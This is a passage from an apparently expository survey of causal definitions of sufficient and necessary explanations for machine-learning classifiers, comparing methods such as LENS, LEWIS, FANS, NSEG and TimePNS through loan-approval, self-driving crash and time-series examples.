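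In an example from Beckers, a bank approves a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 scores 200,000, so the bank refuses. With savings held fixed, the applicant would need an income above 100,000. But if savings grow by 30 for every extra 100 of income, an income above 85,000 is enough. The lower figure could mislead an applicant who raised their income to 86,000 and spent the extra savings. Beckers therefore proposes that an explanation should also list the variables that must keep behaving as usual, in this case savings.

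Acting on a sufficient condition can be a bad idea for a different reason. Suppose a fire in an office sets off the sprinklers, which put it out before the building burns down. If the sprinklers work, a fire is sufficient for the building to survive, but lighting one is a bad way to protect the building. Beckers counts part of a sufficient explanation as a cause only if replacing it with an alternative would not give a better explanation. Replacing the fire with no fire gives a better explanation, because the building would then survive even if the sprinklers were broken. The fire is therefore not a cause of the building's survival.

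### Explanations and what the listener knows

A cause may be a poor explanation for someone who already knows about it. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) treats an explanation as a fact that the listener does not yet know and that would, if true, be a cause in every situation the listener considers possible. For example, if someone asks why Mr Johansson has lung cancer and already knows that he worked with asbestos, they may need to hear how asbestos fibres cause cancer, while someone who already knows about the fibres needs to hear about his job.

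Halpern later revised the account. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, apply the revised version, which evaluates an explanation X = x against a set K of situations that the listener considers possible. It has four conditions:

- Setting X = x produces the outcome in every situation in K.
- Wherever X = x and the outcome both hold, at least one member of X = x is part of an actual cause.
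- No smaller part of X = x meets these requirements.
- X = x and the outcome hold together in at least one situation in K.

If K contains all eight possible loan applications, the explanations of the approval are the minimal sufficient sets, {x₃} and {x₁, x₂}. Chockler and Halpern proved that the second condition follows from the others if the features do not affect one another, K includes every possible input, and the output can vary. If the listener already knows that the applicant has savings, K shrinks to the four applications with x₂ = 1, and the job alone becomes an explanation.

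Few everyday explanations hold in every situation. Halpern and Pearl call a holiday in the Canary Islands a partial explanation of a suntan, with a goodness of 0.9 if there is a 90 per cent chance that it was sunny there. Halpern's revised definition uses two such numbers, one for causation and one for sufficiency. Mothilal and colleagues adapted these into scores for judging explanation methods.

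The choice of K matters most for rare outcomes. Almost no brain scans from the general population show a tumour, so nearly any single pixel seems sufficient with high probability for the output "no tumour". Chockler and Halpern recommend using scans of patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and requiring both numbers to be very close to 1. An explanation of "no tumour" would then have to include pixels from all the likely tumour sites.

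### The cost of exact answers, and a relaxation

Confirming by brute force that 5 out of 20 yes-or-no features are sufficient requires trying all 32,768 combinations of the other 15. Finding the set is even harder. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single variable is an actual cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For a group, one also has to rule out every smaller group. When inputs do not affect one another, testing one yes-or-no feature takes a single run, so the hard part in that case is finding groups and showing that they are minimal.

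Exact answers are practical for some models. Ignatiev and colleagues used logical solvers to find every minimal set of both kinds for every input in six datasets. Their classifiers combined 50 small decision trees per class. The average time per input ranged from 0.1 to 17 seconds across datasets, and the slowest input took 193 seconds. Inputs had between 1.8 and 59 minimal sufficient sets on average, so a method that reports only one often leaves out many.

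All-or-nothing sets also don't reflect how confident a model is. In an example from *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), a sufficient set of pixels gave the same label as the whole image, but with a confidence of only 0.04. Matching the whole image's confidence required 82 per cent of the pixels.

In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024) replace the yes-or-no tests with distances. To measure sufficiency, they keep the features in a set S, draw the others from a reference distribution and average the output. The sufficiency gap is the distance between this average and the original prediction. To measure necessity, they redraw the features in S and keep the rest. The necessity gap is the distance between the new average and the baseline, which is the average output when every feature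 is redrawn. A set is sufficient or necessary to within a tolerance ε if the relevant gap is at most ε.

If each loan feature is present half the time, independently of the others, the baseline is 0.625. For the applicant with all three features, the gaps are:

| S | Average with S kept | Sufficiency gap | Average with S redrawn | Necessity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x₁} | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 |
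| {x₃} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.375 |
| {x₁, x₂} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.375 |
| {x₁, x₃} | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

Bharti and colleagues then look for the set, up to a chosen size, that minimises α × (sufficiency gap) + (1 − α) × (necessity gap), where α is a weight between 0 and 1. With α = 1/2 and at most two features, {x₁, x₃} and, by symmetry, {x₂, x₃} score 0.0625, while {x₃} scores 0.1875. All three sets have a sufficiency gap of 0, so a search for sufficiency alone could not distinguish them. A set with a combined score of t has a sufficiency gap of at most t/α and a necessity gap of at most t/(1 − α), so neither gap can exceed 0.125 for the two tied sets.

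Part of the hitting-set relation still holds in this version. A sufficient set and a necessary set must share a feature if ε is less than half the distance from the prediction to the baseline and one of the two sets still meets its ε tolerance no matter how many features are added to it.

As with PN, the result depends on the reference distribution. Having neither the job nor the guarantor would flip the decision, but the necessity gap of {x₁, x₃} is not 0 because removed features are redrawn at random, which sometimes puts one of them back. If removal always made a feature absent, the baseline and the necessity gap would both be 0. Finding the best set is still NP-hard in general, though approximate methods exist. The Anchors method relaxes only sufficiency, accepting features that fix the output with high probability.

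### Reproducing a crash and avoiding it

An engineer needs a sufficient set to reproduce a failure and a necessary set to prevent it. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) explains crashes of a simulated self-driving car using sufficient sets of obstacles. A later paper from the same group, *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026), adds necessary sets.

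A neural network steers a car along a track with 15 to 19 obstacles. After a crash, the researchers remove obstacles and rerun the simulation. A sufficient set is a minimal group that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track. A necessary set is a minimal group whose removal from the original scene changes the outcome. Because removing one obstacle does not move the others, these necessary sets are actual causes under Halpern's modified definition.

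Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were sufficient to cause one crash, and so were 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone did not prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 were still there. Removing both 1 and 3 prevented it, although those two could not have caused it by themselves. An engineer could keep 3, 5 and 6 and vary the rest of the scene to produce more failures for debugging, or move 1 and 3 to repair this scene.

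Yaacov and colleagues remark that neither kind of explanation can be deduced from the other. This is true of any single set. The hitting-set argument would let us derive each full list from the other if adding an obstacle never prevented a crash, but an extra obstacle may well make a car steer onto a safer path. For the same reason, their sufficient sets guarantee less than logically sufficient sets do. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 cause the crash on an otherwise empty track, but may not do so when other obstacles are added, so each new scene has to be run separately.

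To find necessary sets quickly, the researchers estimate each obstacle's degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary set containing it. (In the loan example, each feature's responsibility is 1/2.) They remove 50 random groups of obstacles, estimate responsibility from the groups whose removal changes the outcome, and then remove obstacles in order of responsibility until the outcome changes. Finally, they undo any unneeded removals. They never remove the obstacle that the car hit, since that would trivially prevent the crash.

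On each of 15 track designs in two simulators, this took fewer runs on average than trying all groups in order of size, but the reduction varied widely. The average fell from 161 runs to 52 on one track with 15 obstacles, but only from 340 to 324 on another with 19.

The researchers also used necessary sets to look for small changes to a scene that would avoid the crash, moving only the obstacles in those sets. In the simpler simulator, both this method and random search always succeeded within 400 runs, but using necessary sets led to smaller changes. On one track with 19 obstacles, the average distance from the original scene was 0.42, compared with 1.03 for random search and 0.67 for DeCaF, an earlier method that learns a model of the car's behaviour. In the more realistic simulator, the method based on necessary sets also succeeded most often.

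An engineer should still check that the repaired run is safe, because the definition counts hitting a different obstacle as a changed outcome. The tests also use stationary obstacles. On a real road, removing one vehicle would change how the other drivers behave, so an explanation would have to model their reactions as well as the car's.

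## Sufficiency and necessity as precision and recall

A set of features that fixes the output in 99 cases out of 100 fails the test for a sufficient set. The test also doesn't distinguish a set that accounts for most approvals from one that accounts for a handful. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) introduced LENS, a method that replaces the test with two scores. A journal version (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2022) argues for the method's definitions at more length.

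The scores treat a condition as a way of predicting what the classifier will do. Take the loan rule f = (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃, with x₁ for a job, x₂ for savings and x₃ for a guarantor, and suppose someone predicts that the bank will approve exactly the applicants who have a guarantor. Machine learning researchers judge predictions like this by their precision, the share of predicted approvals that really are approvals, and their recall, the share of real approvals that the prediction catches. For a condition c and an output y:

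- LENS sufficiency is P(y | c), the precision.
- LENS necessity is P(c | y), the recall.

The bank approves five of the eight possible applications. These are the four with a guarantor and the one with a job and savings but no guarantor. If all eight applications are equally common, x₃ = 1 has a LENS sufficiency of 4/4 = 1 and a LENS necessity of 4/5 = 0.8.

### The search for minimal factors

A user of LENS supplies four things:

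- The target function f is the classifier to explain.
- The context D is a probability distribution over the cases on which LENS runs the classifier. It includes the choice of reference distribution.
- The factors C are the candidate conditions, each of which a case either meets or doesn't. A factor can be about the input ("has a guarantor") or about how the case arose ("an intervention raised this income above $50,000").
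- The preference order ranks some factors above others. Usually shorter is better, but an applicant who has just started a well-paid job may prefer saving more to going back to college, even if either would secure the loan.

The user also chooses a threshold, τ. A factor is τ-minimal if its LENS sufficiency is at least τ and no preferred factor also reaches τ. The search has four steps:

1. Draw cases from the context and run the classifier on them.
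2. Sort the candidate factors so that preferred ones come first.
3. Go through the list, skipping any factor to which an already accepted one is preferred. For the others, estimate sufficiency by counting, and accept those that reach τ.
4. Report the cumulative necessity, which is the share of cases with output y that meet at least one accepted factor.

Suppose the candidates for the loan rule are all combinations of present features, a combination is preferred to any larger one that contains it, and τ is 0.9.

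| Factor | LENS sufficiency | LENS necessity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 0.75 | 0.6 | rejected |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.75 | 0.6 | rejected |
| x₃ = 1 | 1 | 0.8 | accepted |
| x₁ = x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0.4 | accepted |
| Any larger set containing x₃ = 1 | 1 | 0.4 or less | skipped |

The two accepted factors are the minimal sufficient sets that the logical method found. Together they cover all five approvals, so their cumulative necessity is 1. This is less than 0.8 + 0.4 because the applicant with all three features meets both factors.

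Raising the threshold leaves fewer factors, which tends to lower the cumulative necessity. If the only candidates were single features, a threshold of 0.9 would leave just x₃ = 1, covering 80 per cent of approvals, while 0.7 would admit all three features and cover every approval. The preference order also affects the result. If a user always preferred the factor with the fewest conditions, LENS would skip the pair and return only x₃ = 1.

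Watson and colleagues prove that, given each candidate's exact sufficiency, LENS returns every τ-minimal factor and nothing else. This follows almost immediately because the search considers every candidate. When sufficiency is estimated from a sample, LENS applies a binomial test to each factor, and they prove that no other method with the same false positive rate finds more τ-minimal factors. The test guards against accepting factors that are insufficient, but not ones that are too long. If the test misses x₃ = 1 by chance, LENS may then accept "a job and a guarantor".

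### Having a feature and needing it

LENS necessity is the share of approved applicants who have a feature. Pearl's probability of necessity (PN) is the share of approved applicants with the feature who would have been denied the loan without that feature.

| Factor | LENS sufficiency | PS | LENS necessity | PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1/3 |

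Three of the five approved applicants have a job, which gives 0.6. Of those three, only the one with savings and no guarantor needs the job to be approved, which gives 1/3.

Watson and colleagues defend their definition by appealing to logic, where "x is necessary for y" can be written as "if y, then x" or as "if not x, then not y". These are logically equivalent, but the corresponding probabilities, P(x | y) and P(not y | not x), usually differ. They call P(x | y), which LENS uses, the converse form of necessity, and P(not y | not x), which they associate with Pearl, the inverse form. The two probabilities are equal when as many cases have both the factor and the output as have neither. To show how much they can differ, Watson and colleagues imagine 100 loan applicants, half of whom have a bachelor's degree.

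| | Degree | No degree |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 5 | 10 |
| Denied | 45 | 40 |

Only 5 of the 15 approved applicants have a degree, so the converse form gives a necessity of 1/3. The inverse form gives 4/5, because 40 of the 50 applicants without a degree were denied. Watson and colleagues find 4/5 absurd, since most approved applicants had no degree, and say the figure is better read as the sufficiency of lacking a degree for denial. They add that the same argument would apply if the table came from a randomised trial.

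The example counts against P(denied | no degree) as a measure of necessity, but PN is a different quantity, which concerns only people who have a degree and were approved. If the table came from a trial, Tian and Pearl's bounds would allow any PN from 0 to 1, because so few people with degrees were approved that the degree might have been necessary for all of those approvals or for none. The two measures also differ for the loan rule, even with complete information. For x₁, the inverse form gives 0.5 and PN is 1/3.

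The converse form also has a weakness, because it rises with the frequency of the factor. Suppose 90 of the 100 applicants had degrees and the approval rates stayed at 10 per cent with a degree and 20 per cent without. Then 9 of the 11 approved applicants would have degrees, and the LENS necessity of a degree would be 0.82, although graduates would be half as likely as other applicants to get the loan. If half of all applicants have a feature that the classifier doesn't use and that is unrelated to the other features, its LENS necessity is 0.5. That is higher than the 0.4 for having both a job and savings, even though having both guarantees approval.

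Watson and colleagues expect factors that explain nothing to score low on both measures. A common feature can explain nothing and still score high on necessity, but the threshold on sufficiency usually excludes such features. The unused feature would have a sufficiency of 0.625, the overall approval rate, so it would fail at τ = 0.9. The threshold doesn't exclude these features when one output is very common, as with brain scans that almost never show a tumour.

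Another argument for the converse form is that it can express more than Pearl's definitions, which supply only two measures. LENS can also score the absence of a factor as an explanation of the other output, which gives four measures in all. For example, the absence of a guarantor has a sufficiency of 3/4 for refusal and a necessity of 1, since nobody with a guarantor is refused. Watson and colleagues show that both of Pearl's measures are LENS sufficiencies in a specially built context.

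For x₁, the context mixes two groups of edited applications in equal parts. The first group is the approved applications with a job, edited to remove the job, and a third of these are then refused. The second is the refused applications without a job, edited to add one, and half of these are then approved. Each application is tagged "removed" or "added". The LENS sufficiency of "added" for approval is 1/2, which is PS, and that of "removed" for refusal is 1/3, which is PN. This context is easy to build for a classifier, but building it for an outcome in the world requires the same causal assumptions as Pearl's quantities.

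### Three familiar methods as sufficiency measures

Shapley values divide the credit for a prediction among the features. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. The calculation starts with a value v(S) for every set of features S. This value is the average output when the features in S are kept and the rest are redrawn, the same average that the sufficiency gap uses. If the output is either 0 or 1 and the prediction being explained is 1, v(S) equals the LENS sufficiency of "the features in S kept their values".

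For the applicant with all three features, v is 0.625 with nothing kept, 0.75 with only the job or only the savings kept, and 1 with any other set. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount that adding it raises v, over all six orders of adding the features. The guarantor adds 0.375 when it comes first, 0.25 when it comes second and nothing when it comes last, so its Shapley value is (0.375 + 0.25 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.208. The job and the savings get 0.083 each. These values rank the features, but the applicant can't tell from them that a job and savings would have been enough without a guarantor, which LENS reports directly.

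The Anchors method searches for rules, such as "has a guarantor", whose precision is at least τ, and selects the one with the greatest coverage, the share of all inputs to which it applies. A rule's precision is its LENS sufficiency in a context where the rule holds and the other features vary. Watson and colleagues say that Anchors has nothing like their necessity measure. This slightly overstates the difference for a single rule because, by Bayes' theorem, LENS necessity equals coverage times precision divided by the overall rate of the output, if all of these use the same distribution. For the guarantor rule, this is 0.5 × 1 / 0.625 = 0.8. Because Anchors returns only one rule, it does lack the list of alternative factors and the cumulative score.

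Counterfactual recourse means telling someone what change would get them a different decision. In LENS terms, it is the cheapest factor whose sufficiency for the other output reaches the threshold:

c* = the c with the lowest cost such that P(other output | c) ≥ τ

Suppose the bank refuses an applicant who has a job but no savings or guarantor. Getting either savings or a guarantor would lead to approval with probability 1, so the advice depends on which is easier for that person to get. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes reasons of this kind, where adding something absent would change the decision, from reasons where removing something present would change it. The two kinds satisfy different sets of axioms, so neither can replace the other.

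### How LENS compared with existing tools

In their experiments, Watson and colleagues mostly built contexts by mixing the input with reference cases that had received the other output. Copying some of the input's values into reference cases tests whether those values are enough for the original output, while copying reference values into the input tests which changes are enough to flip that output.

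The first experiment compared LENS with SHAP, a widely used program for estimating Shapley values, on 50 applicants from a German credit dataset and 25 emails from a spam dataset. For each size from one to nine features, it compared SHAP's top-ranked features with the best LENS set of that size. The LENS sets had higher sufficiency at every size. This was nearly guaranteed, because LENS selects its sets by sufficiency. But the comparison does show that the features with the highest Shapley values aren't always the most sufficient together.

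The comparison with Anchors used 100 German credit inputs and a threshold of 0.9. Anchors missed the threshold on 14 per cent of the inputs, while LENS met it on all of them. Anchors lets users set the risk of missing the threshold that they will accept, and the researchers left this at the default of 0.1. They acknowledge in an appendix that Anchors might match LENS with a lower setting, but they expect most users to keep the default.

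In one example, a film-review classifier wrongly labelled "read book forget movie" as positive. LENS found that "read", "forget" and "movie" were together sufficient for the positive label, and that replacing any one of them with "plate" made the label negative. Watson and colleagues used "plate" instead of the usual placeholder for an unknown word because the classifier treated that placeholder as positive. A different neutral word might have given a different explanation.

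DiCE is a program that suggests varied changes that would reverse a decision. LENS and DiCE were compared on 50 people from the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict income. For the vast majority of them, the changes LENS suggested were closer on average to the person's current values than those DiCE suggested. DiCE never found a minimal option that LENS had missed.

LENS can have a higher average cost than DiCE even when it finds the lowest-cost changes, as one of the researchers' examples shows. For an unmarried 42-year-old government employee, LENS found that changing either education or marital status alone would be enough, at a cost of 1 each. DiCE's five suggestions all included education and cost between 3.2 and 11.6. But LENS also had to find options involving neither education nor marital status. These cost between 12.2 and 19.3 and raised its average to 9.2, against 6.8 for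 DiCE. The cost measure also treats getting married as no harder than gaining a qualification, and a real user would want to change that.

In the last experiment, the researchers looked for recourse for a 23-year-old man the bank had refused, both with and without a causal model. He had a skilled job and little in savings. For the causal model, the researchers assumed a diagram in which age and sex influence the other features, and fitted its equations to the data.

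| Without the causal model | Cost | With the causal model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly skilled job | 1 | Age 24 | 0.07 |
| Current account not recorded | 1 | Female | 1 |
| Loan of 30 months | 1.25 | Highly skilled job | 1 |
| Age 34, savings not recorded | 1.84 | Rented housing | 1 |
| Age 65, owns home | 4.23 | Savings not recorded | 1 |

With the causal model, changing a feature near the start of the diagram has more effect, because it also changes the features it influences. The example shows this, but it is poor evidence that waiting a year would help the applicant. The threshold in this experiment was 0, so a listed change did not have to work with high probability. Whenever a feature changed, the researchers also redrew everything downstream of it with fresh random noise, whereas Pearl's counterfactual would keep this man's own noise. Some of the apparent benefit of turning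 24 may therefore come from redrawing his job, savings and housing at random.

### Whether explanations have to be causal

In *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021) warn that existing methods can give "incorrect and misleading explanations" because they measure the correlation between inputs and outputs, not the causal relationship. Their own method, LEWIS, scores features with Pearl's quantities. Watson and colleagues took the warning as a rejection of every non-causal use of "necessary" and "sufficient", and replied that people commonly and properly use the words in logical and probabilistic senses too. Galhotra and colleagues were criticising correlation-based explanation methods in general, so the reply only partly addresses their criticism. The two groups do still disagree about whether a conditional probability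 can explain a decision.

Suppose the loan form also asks whether the applicant wants email updates. Everyone with a guarantor says yes, everyone else says no, and the classifier doesn't use the answer. If the context is the set of applications the bank has received, wanting emails has a LENS sufficiency of 1 and necessity of 0.8, the same as having a guarantor. PN and PS are both 0, because changing the answer never changes the decision. Here the warning from Galhotra and colleagues is right. But if each answer in the context varies independently, the sufficiency of wanting emails falls to 0.625, the overall approval rate, and LENS rejects it. LENS can therefore give a causal account of a model's output, provided the user builds the context by intervening on the inputs.

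Beckers accepts measures of association for explaining a model's own behaviour, but holds that advice about actions requires a causal model of the world. In Beckers's example, a bank's customers all take out a safety deposit box once their savings pass 1,000,000. Everyone with a box gets a loan, so Anchors would accept the box as a sufficient explanation. But taking out a box would not help an applicant, because the loan depends on income and savings. The two camps are close on this point. Galhotra and colleagues also define recourse as the easiest change whose sufficiency reaches a threshold, and LENS can use a causal model when the user has one.

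Recent papers still use Pearl's form of the definitions. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) examines whether removing the parts of a time series that preserve a prediction on their own would change that prediction. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) scores rules by PN, PS and PNS.

### Too many subsets, and the choice of context

Like the exact searches for sufficient sets, LENS is exhaustive and becomes slow when there are many features. A preference order can remove many candidate factors, as it did in the loan example, but running LENS on the raw pixels of an image is still infeasible. Watson and colleagues suggest first grouping the data into a few meaningful parts. They reduced each email to about ten, such as the sender, the subject line and the first sentence. They also note that people struggle to use explanations with many conditions. That is a good reason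 to report short factors, but the model's behaviour may not have a short explanation.

For some kinds of data, no part of the input is sufficient. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) examine explanations that select a piece of a text or molecule. The review "great" is positive but "not great" is negative, so even the full text of the first review does not guarantee a positive label when it appears inside a longer one. They prove that sufficient explanations exist for every input exactly when no input is contained in another with a different label. Nine of the ten datasets they examined fail this condition. They also show that this problem can keep the maximum probabilistic sufficiency below 1. A table with fixed columns, like the loan form, always meets the condition because no complete row can be part of another.

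The context affects every type of score. If only 10 per cent of applicants had guarantors, and jobs and savings stayed as common as before, the bank would approve 32.5 per cent of applicants. The LENS necessity of a guarantor would fall from 0.8 to 0.31, and that of having both a job and savings would rise from 0.4 to 0.77. The PN of a guarantor would stay at 0.75, because it depends on how often approved applicants with a guarantor also have both a job and savings. The PN of a job, however, would rise from 1/3 to 0.82, because fewer applicants would have a guarantor. When features are independent, PN depends on how common the alternatives to a feature are, while LENS necessity also depends on how common the feature itself is.

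## Feature scores and masks built on the joint probability

LENS replaces Pearl's quantities with conditional probabilities. Other explanation methods keep PN, PS and PNS, and either give each feature a score or search for the mask (a selection of features to keep) with the highest PNS. Each method must choose what to change and how to replace anything it removes, and some of these choices alter what the probabilities mean.

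### Attributes that the classifier never sees

LEWIS, the method of Galhotra and colleagues, intervenes on a person's attributes in the world as well as on the entries in the classifier's input. The user supplies a causal graph of how the attributes affect one another, so changing one attribute also changes everything downstream of it. The classifier then makes its decision from the resulting attributes.

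Suppose a bank approves every applicant who has savings and doesn't ask about jobs. Of the applicants with a job, 80 per cent have savings, compared with 30 per cent of the others. The application form has no entry for jobs, so editing it can't show any effect of having one. LEWIS can still score that effect. If nothing affects both jobs and savings, and getting a job never makes anyone lose their savings, the scores are the same as for the revision course under monotonicity: 0.625 for necessity, 0.714 for sufficiency and 0.5 for both jointly. So five in eight of the approved applicants with a job would have been refused without the job. Such indirect influence matters for fairness. Galhotra and colleagues cite an online shop that set prices by how close a customer lived to its competitors. Reporters found that this put people on low incomes at a disadvantage, although income was not an input.

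These scores can't be computed from the classifier alone, because they also depend on what a person's savings would be if they lost their job. LEWIS estimates this effect from past data, which requires a correct causal graph, measurements of any confounders, and monotonicity. A user without a causal graph has to estimate one, and *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery* (2024) does this for credit ratings.

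Galhotra and colleagues tested the monotonicity assumption on synthetic credit data with known equations. They violated the assumption by making greater age sometimes help and sometimes hurt an applicant's chance of approval. The estimated scores stayed within 5 per cent of the true ones as long as raising age would have reversed fewer than a quarter of the approvals at the lower age.

On the same kind of synthetic data, SHAP scored age and sex close to 0 because they affected the output only through other attributes. Galhotra and colleagues treat this as a flaw in SHAP, but a score near 0 is correct if the aim is to measure which inputs the model uses directly. LEWIS instead measures which facts about people lead to the decision.

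In the German credit dataset, LEWIS gave near-perfect sufficiency scores and low necessity scores to the state of an applicant's current account and their credit history. Improving either would usually reverse a refusal, but worsening one would seldom reverse an approval, since approved applicants tend to have several things in their favour. In the Adult income dataset, age had high necessity and low sufficiency. The dataset records household income for married people, and getting older doesn't by itself change whether someone is married. The correct scores for these real datasets are unknown, so the results could only be compared with earlier studies and with intuition.

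For an attribute with many values, LEWIS compares every pair of values and reports the highest score. A high score may therefore reflect an extreme comparison that is irrelevant to most applicants.

### Features that seem to have the same effect

Most methods for scoring features use a perturbation test, which replaces some features with a baseline value and measures how much the output changes. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* that such tests can give equal scores to features with very different roles. In their example, a classifier outputs 1 if x₁ − x₂ > 1 and 0 otherwise, so a third feature, x₃, has no effect. The input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is 0 for every feature.

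The output is 0 and stays 0 whichever features one replaces, because the largest possible difference is 1 − 0 = 1, which is not greater than 1. A perturbation test therefore gives all three features a score of 0, although x₁ matters for many inputs and x₃ matters for none.

Their method, FANS, also examines similar inputs. It treats "perturbing the features in a set S" as the cause and "the output changes" as the effect. The absence of the cause could be any other perturbation, and FANS approximates it by perturbing the features outside S. This gives two probabilities:

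- PN is the probability that perturbing the other features would leave the output unchanged, given that perturbing S changed it.
- PS is the probability that perturbing S would change the output, given that perturbing the other features left it unchanged.

FANS estimates PS and PN in two stages each. For PS, the factual stage collects inputs that resemble the original on the features outside S and whose output doesn't change when those features are perturbed. The interventional stage takes the same inputs, perturbs S instead and counts how many outputs change. For PN, the factual stage perturbs S and keeps the inputs whose output changes, and the interventional stage perturbs the features outside S and counts how many outputs stay the same. This follows Pearl's three steps, using the evidence to select the cases before the intervention.

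Suppose the data contain ten inputs with x₂ = x₃ = 1, of which six have x₁ = 1 and four have x₁ = 2.5. To score x₁, the factual stage replaces x₂ and x₃ with 0. All ten outputs stay the same, so all ten inputs are kept for the next stage. Setting x₁ to 0 then changes the four outputs that were 1, so PS is 0.4. For x₃, no output changes, so PS is 0. (FANS replaces each chosen feature only with probability 1/2, which would lower the 0.4.) The final score combines PN and PS in the weighted sum that Pearl's quantities satisfy, so x₁ gets a positive score and x₃ gets 0.

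Few real inputs are both close to the original and certain to meet the factual condition. FANS therefore weights every observed input by how close it is and how nearly its output meets the condition, then samples inputs in proportion to these weights. By definition, the neighbourhood size and the threshold for a changed output should maximise PNS, but in practice FANS sets the size by a statistical rule of thumb and the threshold by the largest change in output that tiny random noise produces. To find the best set of features, it lets each feature be partly selected and improves the selection by gradient descent.

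The definitions reverse the usual labels. Because the cause is a perturbation, a high PS means that disturbing the features is enough to change the output, which most other methods would call necessity. The score also describes similar inputs more than the original one. In the example, all of x₁'s score comes from inputs where x₁ is 2.5, while setting x₁ to 0 at (1, 1, 1) does not change the output.

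Chen and colleagues compared FANS with 18 other methods on three image datasets and three graph datasets. On the Citeseer graph, removing the features that FANS ranked highest changed 76 per cent of predictions, compared with 52 per cent for the next best method, and keeping only those features never changed a prediction. Some margins were very small. In a test that removed image features one after another, FANS scored 63.6 on CIFAR10 and the runner-up 63.5. On a synthetic graph where the correct features were known, two other methods found more of them.

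Ablations removed one part of FANS at a time. Without the sufficiency module, keeping the chosen features preserved the prediction less often. Without the necessity module, removing them changed it less often. The definitions don't obviously explain this pattern, because each module applies both tests, one in each stage.

### Masks for graphs, text and time series

NSEG explains graph neural networks, which classify sets of linked nodes, by selecting part of the graph. It optimises Tian and Pearl's lower bound on PNS. For a graph, this bound is the share of trials in which the selected part alone preserves the prediction, minus the share in which the prediction stays the same without that part. If these shares are 0.9 and 0.3, PNS is at least 0.6.

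A search for high PNS can still end with a selection that is mainly sufficient. On two of the graphs in the FANS experiments, keeping only what NSEG selected always preserved the prediction, but removing it changed only 16 per cent of predictions on Citeseer and 7.5 per cent on Pubmed.

Text classifiers can be built to read only a selection of words from the text, called a rationale. Hotel guests who praise the staff often praise the cleanliness too, so a system that rates cleanliness might select "friendly staff" as its rationale. Causal rationalisation, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, selects words by a conditional PNS to leave out those that are merely correlated with the rating. If the rest of the review stays the same, replacing "friendly" should not change the cleanliness rating.

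*Beyond Sufficiency* applies the idea to time series such as heart recordings, with a method called TimePNS. A mask marks the segments to keep. One intervention keeps the marked segments and replaces everything else, and the complementary intervention replaces the marked segments and keeps everything else. The replacements are random draws from a normal distribution fitted to the training data at each time step. The paper defines three probabilities:

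- PN is the probability that removing the segments changes the prediction, given that the segments alone preserve it.
- PS is the probability that the segments alone preserve the prediction, given that removing them changes it.
- PNS is the probability that both happen.

These definitions depart from Pearl's, because each condition is the result of a second intervention. Pearl conditions on what actually happened. Suppose that 100 draws of replacement values for one recording give these results:

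| | Removing the segment changes the prediction | Removing it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The segment alone preserves the prediction | 30 | 10 |
| The segment alone does not preserve it | 30 | 30 |

The paper's PN is 30/40 = 0.75. Pearl's PN conditions on the complete recording having produced this prediction, which is true for all 100 draws, so his PN is 60/100 = 0.6.

The difference matters most when the classifier needs two segments together, as the AND classifier does. Removing either segment always changes the prediction, so Pearl's PN is 1 for each. But the paper's PN is undefined for both, because neither segment preserves the prediction alone. TimePNS applies the same restriction during training by setting its necessity signal to zero whenever the current mask fails to preserve the prediction.

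If we treat the choice between keeping only the segment and keeping only the rest of the series as the cause, and that choice is made at random, then the paper's PN is Pearl's PN for that choice. But the recording that needs explaining contains the whole series, so neither option was taken.

TimePNS doesn't compute these probabilities directly, because optimising the joint probability would take too much computation. It first trains a small, smooth mask that preserves the prediction, and learns hidden factors that could have generated the series. It then changes one factor at a time, propagates the effects while holding the estimated noise fixed, rebuilds the series and records how far the classifier's confidence drops. A second round of training uses these drops to refine the mask. Holding the noise fixed follows Pearl's procedure, but the result depends on how well the hidden factors describe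 real series.

On three synthetic datasets where the important segments were known, TimePNS had the best area under the precision-recall curve, beating the runner-up by between 0.02 and 0.06. It did less well at finding all the important points, scoring 0.32 on one dataset where another method scored 0.43.

An example from an epilepsy dataset shows the benefit of testing necessity. Three methods each selected half of the time steps, and each selection preserved the prediction. Removing the time steps that TimeX, an earlier method, selected lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.001. The drop was 0.514 for TimeX's successor, TimeX++, and 0.740 for TimePNS.

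### Regions in place of features

A mask shows which features matter but not which of their values matter. SNRE, the method in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, learns a region A of inputs and a region B of outputs. For example, A might cover certain combinations of income and debt, and B might be every approval score above 0.8. SNRE describes A with a quadratic equation and learns a mask for the features that appear in it.

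The paper defines PNS for a pair of regions, A and B, using two independent random draws, one input from inside A and one from outside it. PNS is the probability that the first input's output is in B and the second's is not. Because the draws are independent, this is the product of two rates. If 90 per cent of inputs inside A lead to B and 80 per cent of those outside do not, PNS is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

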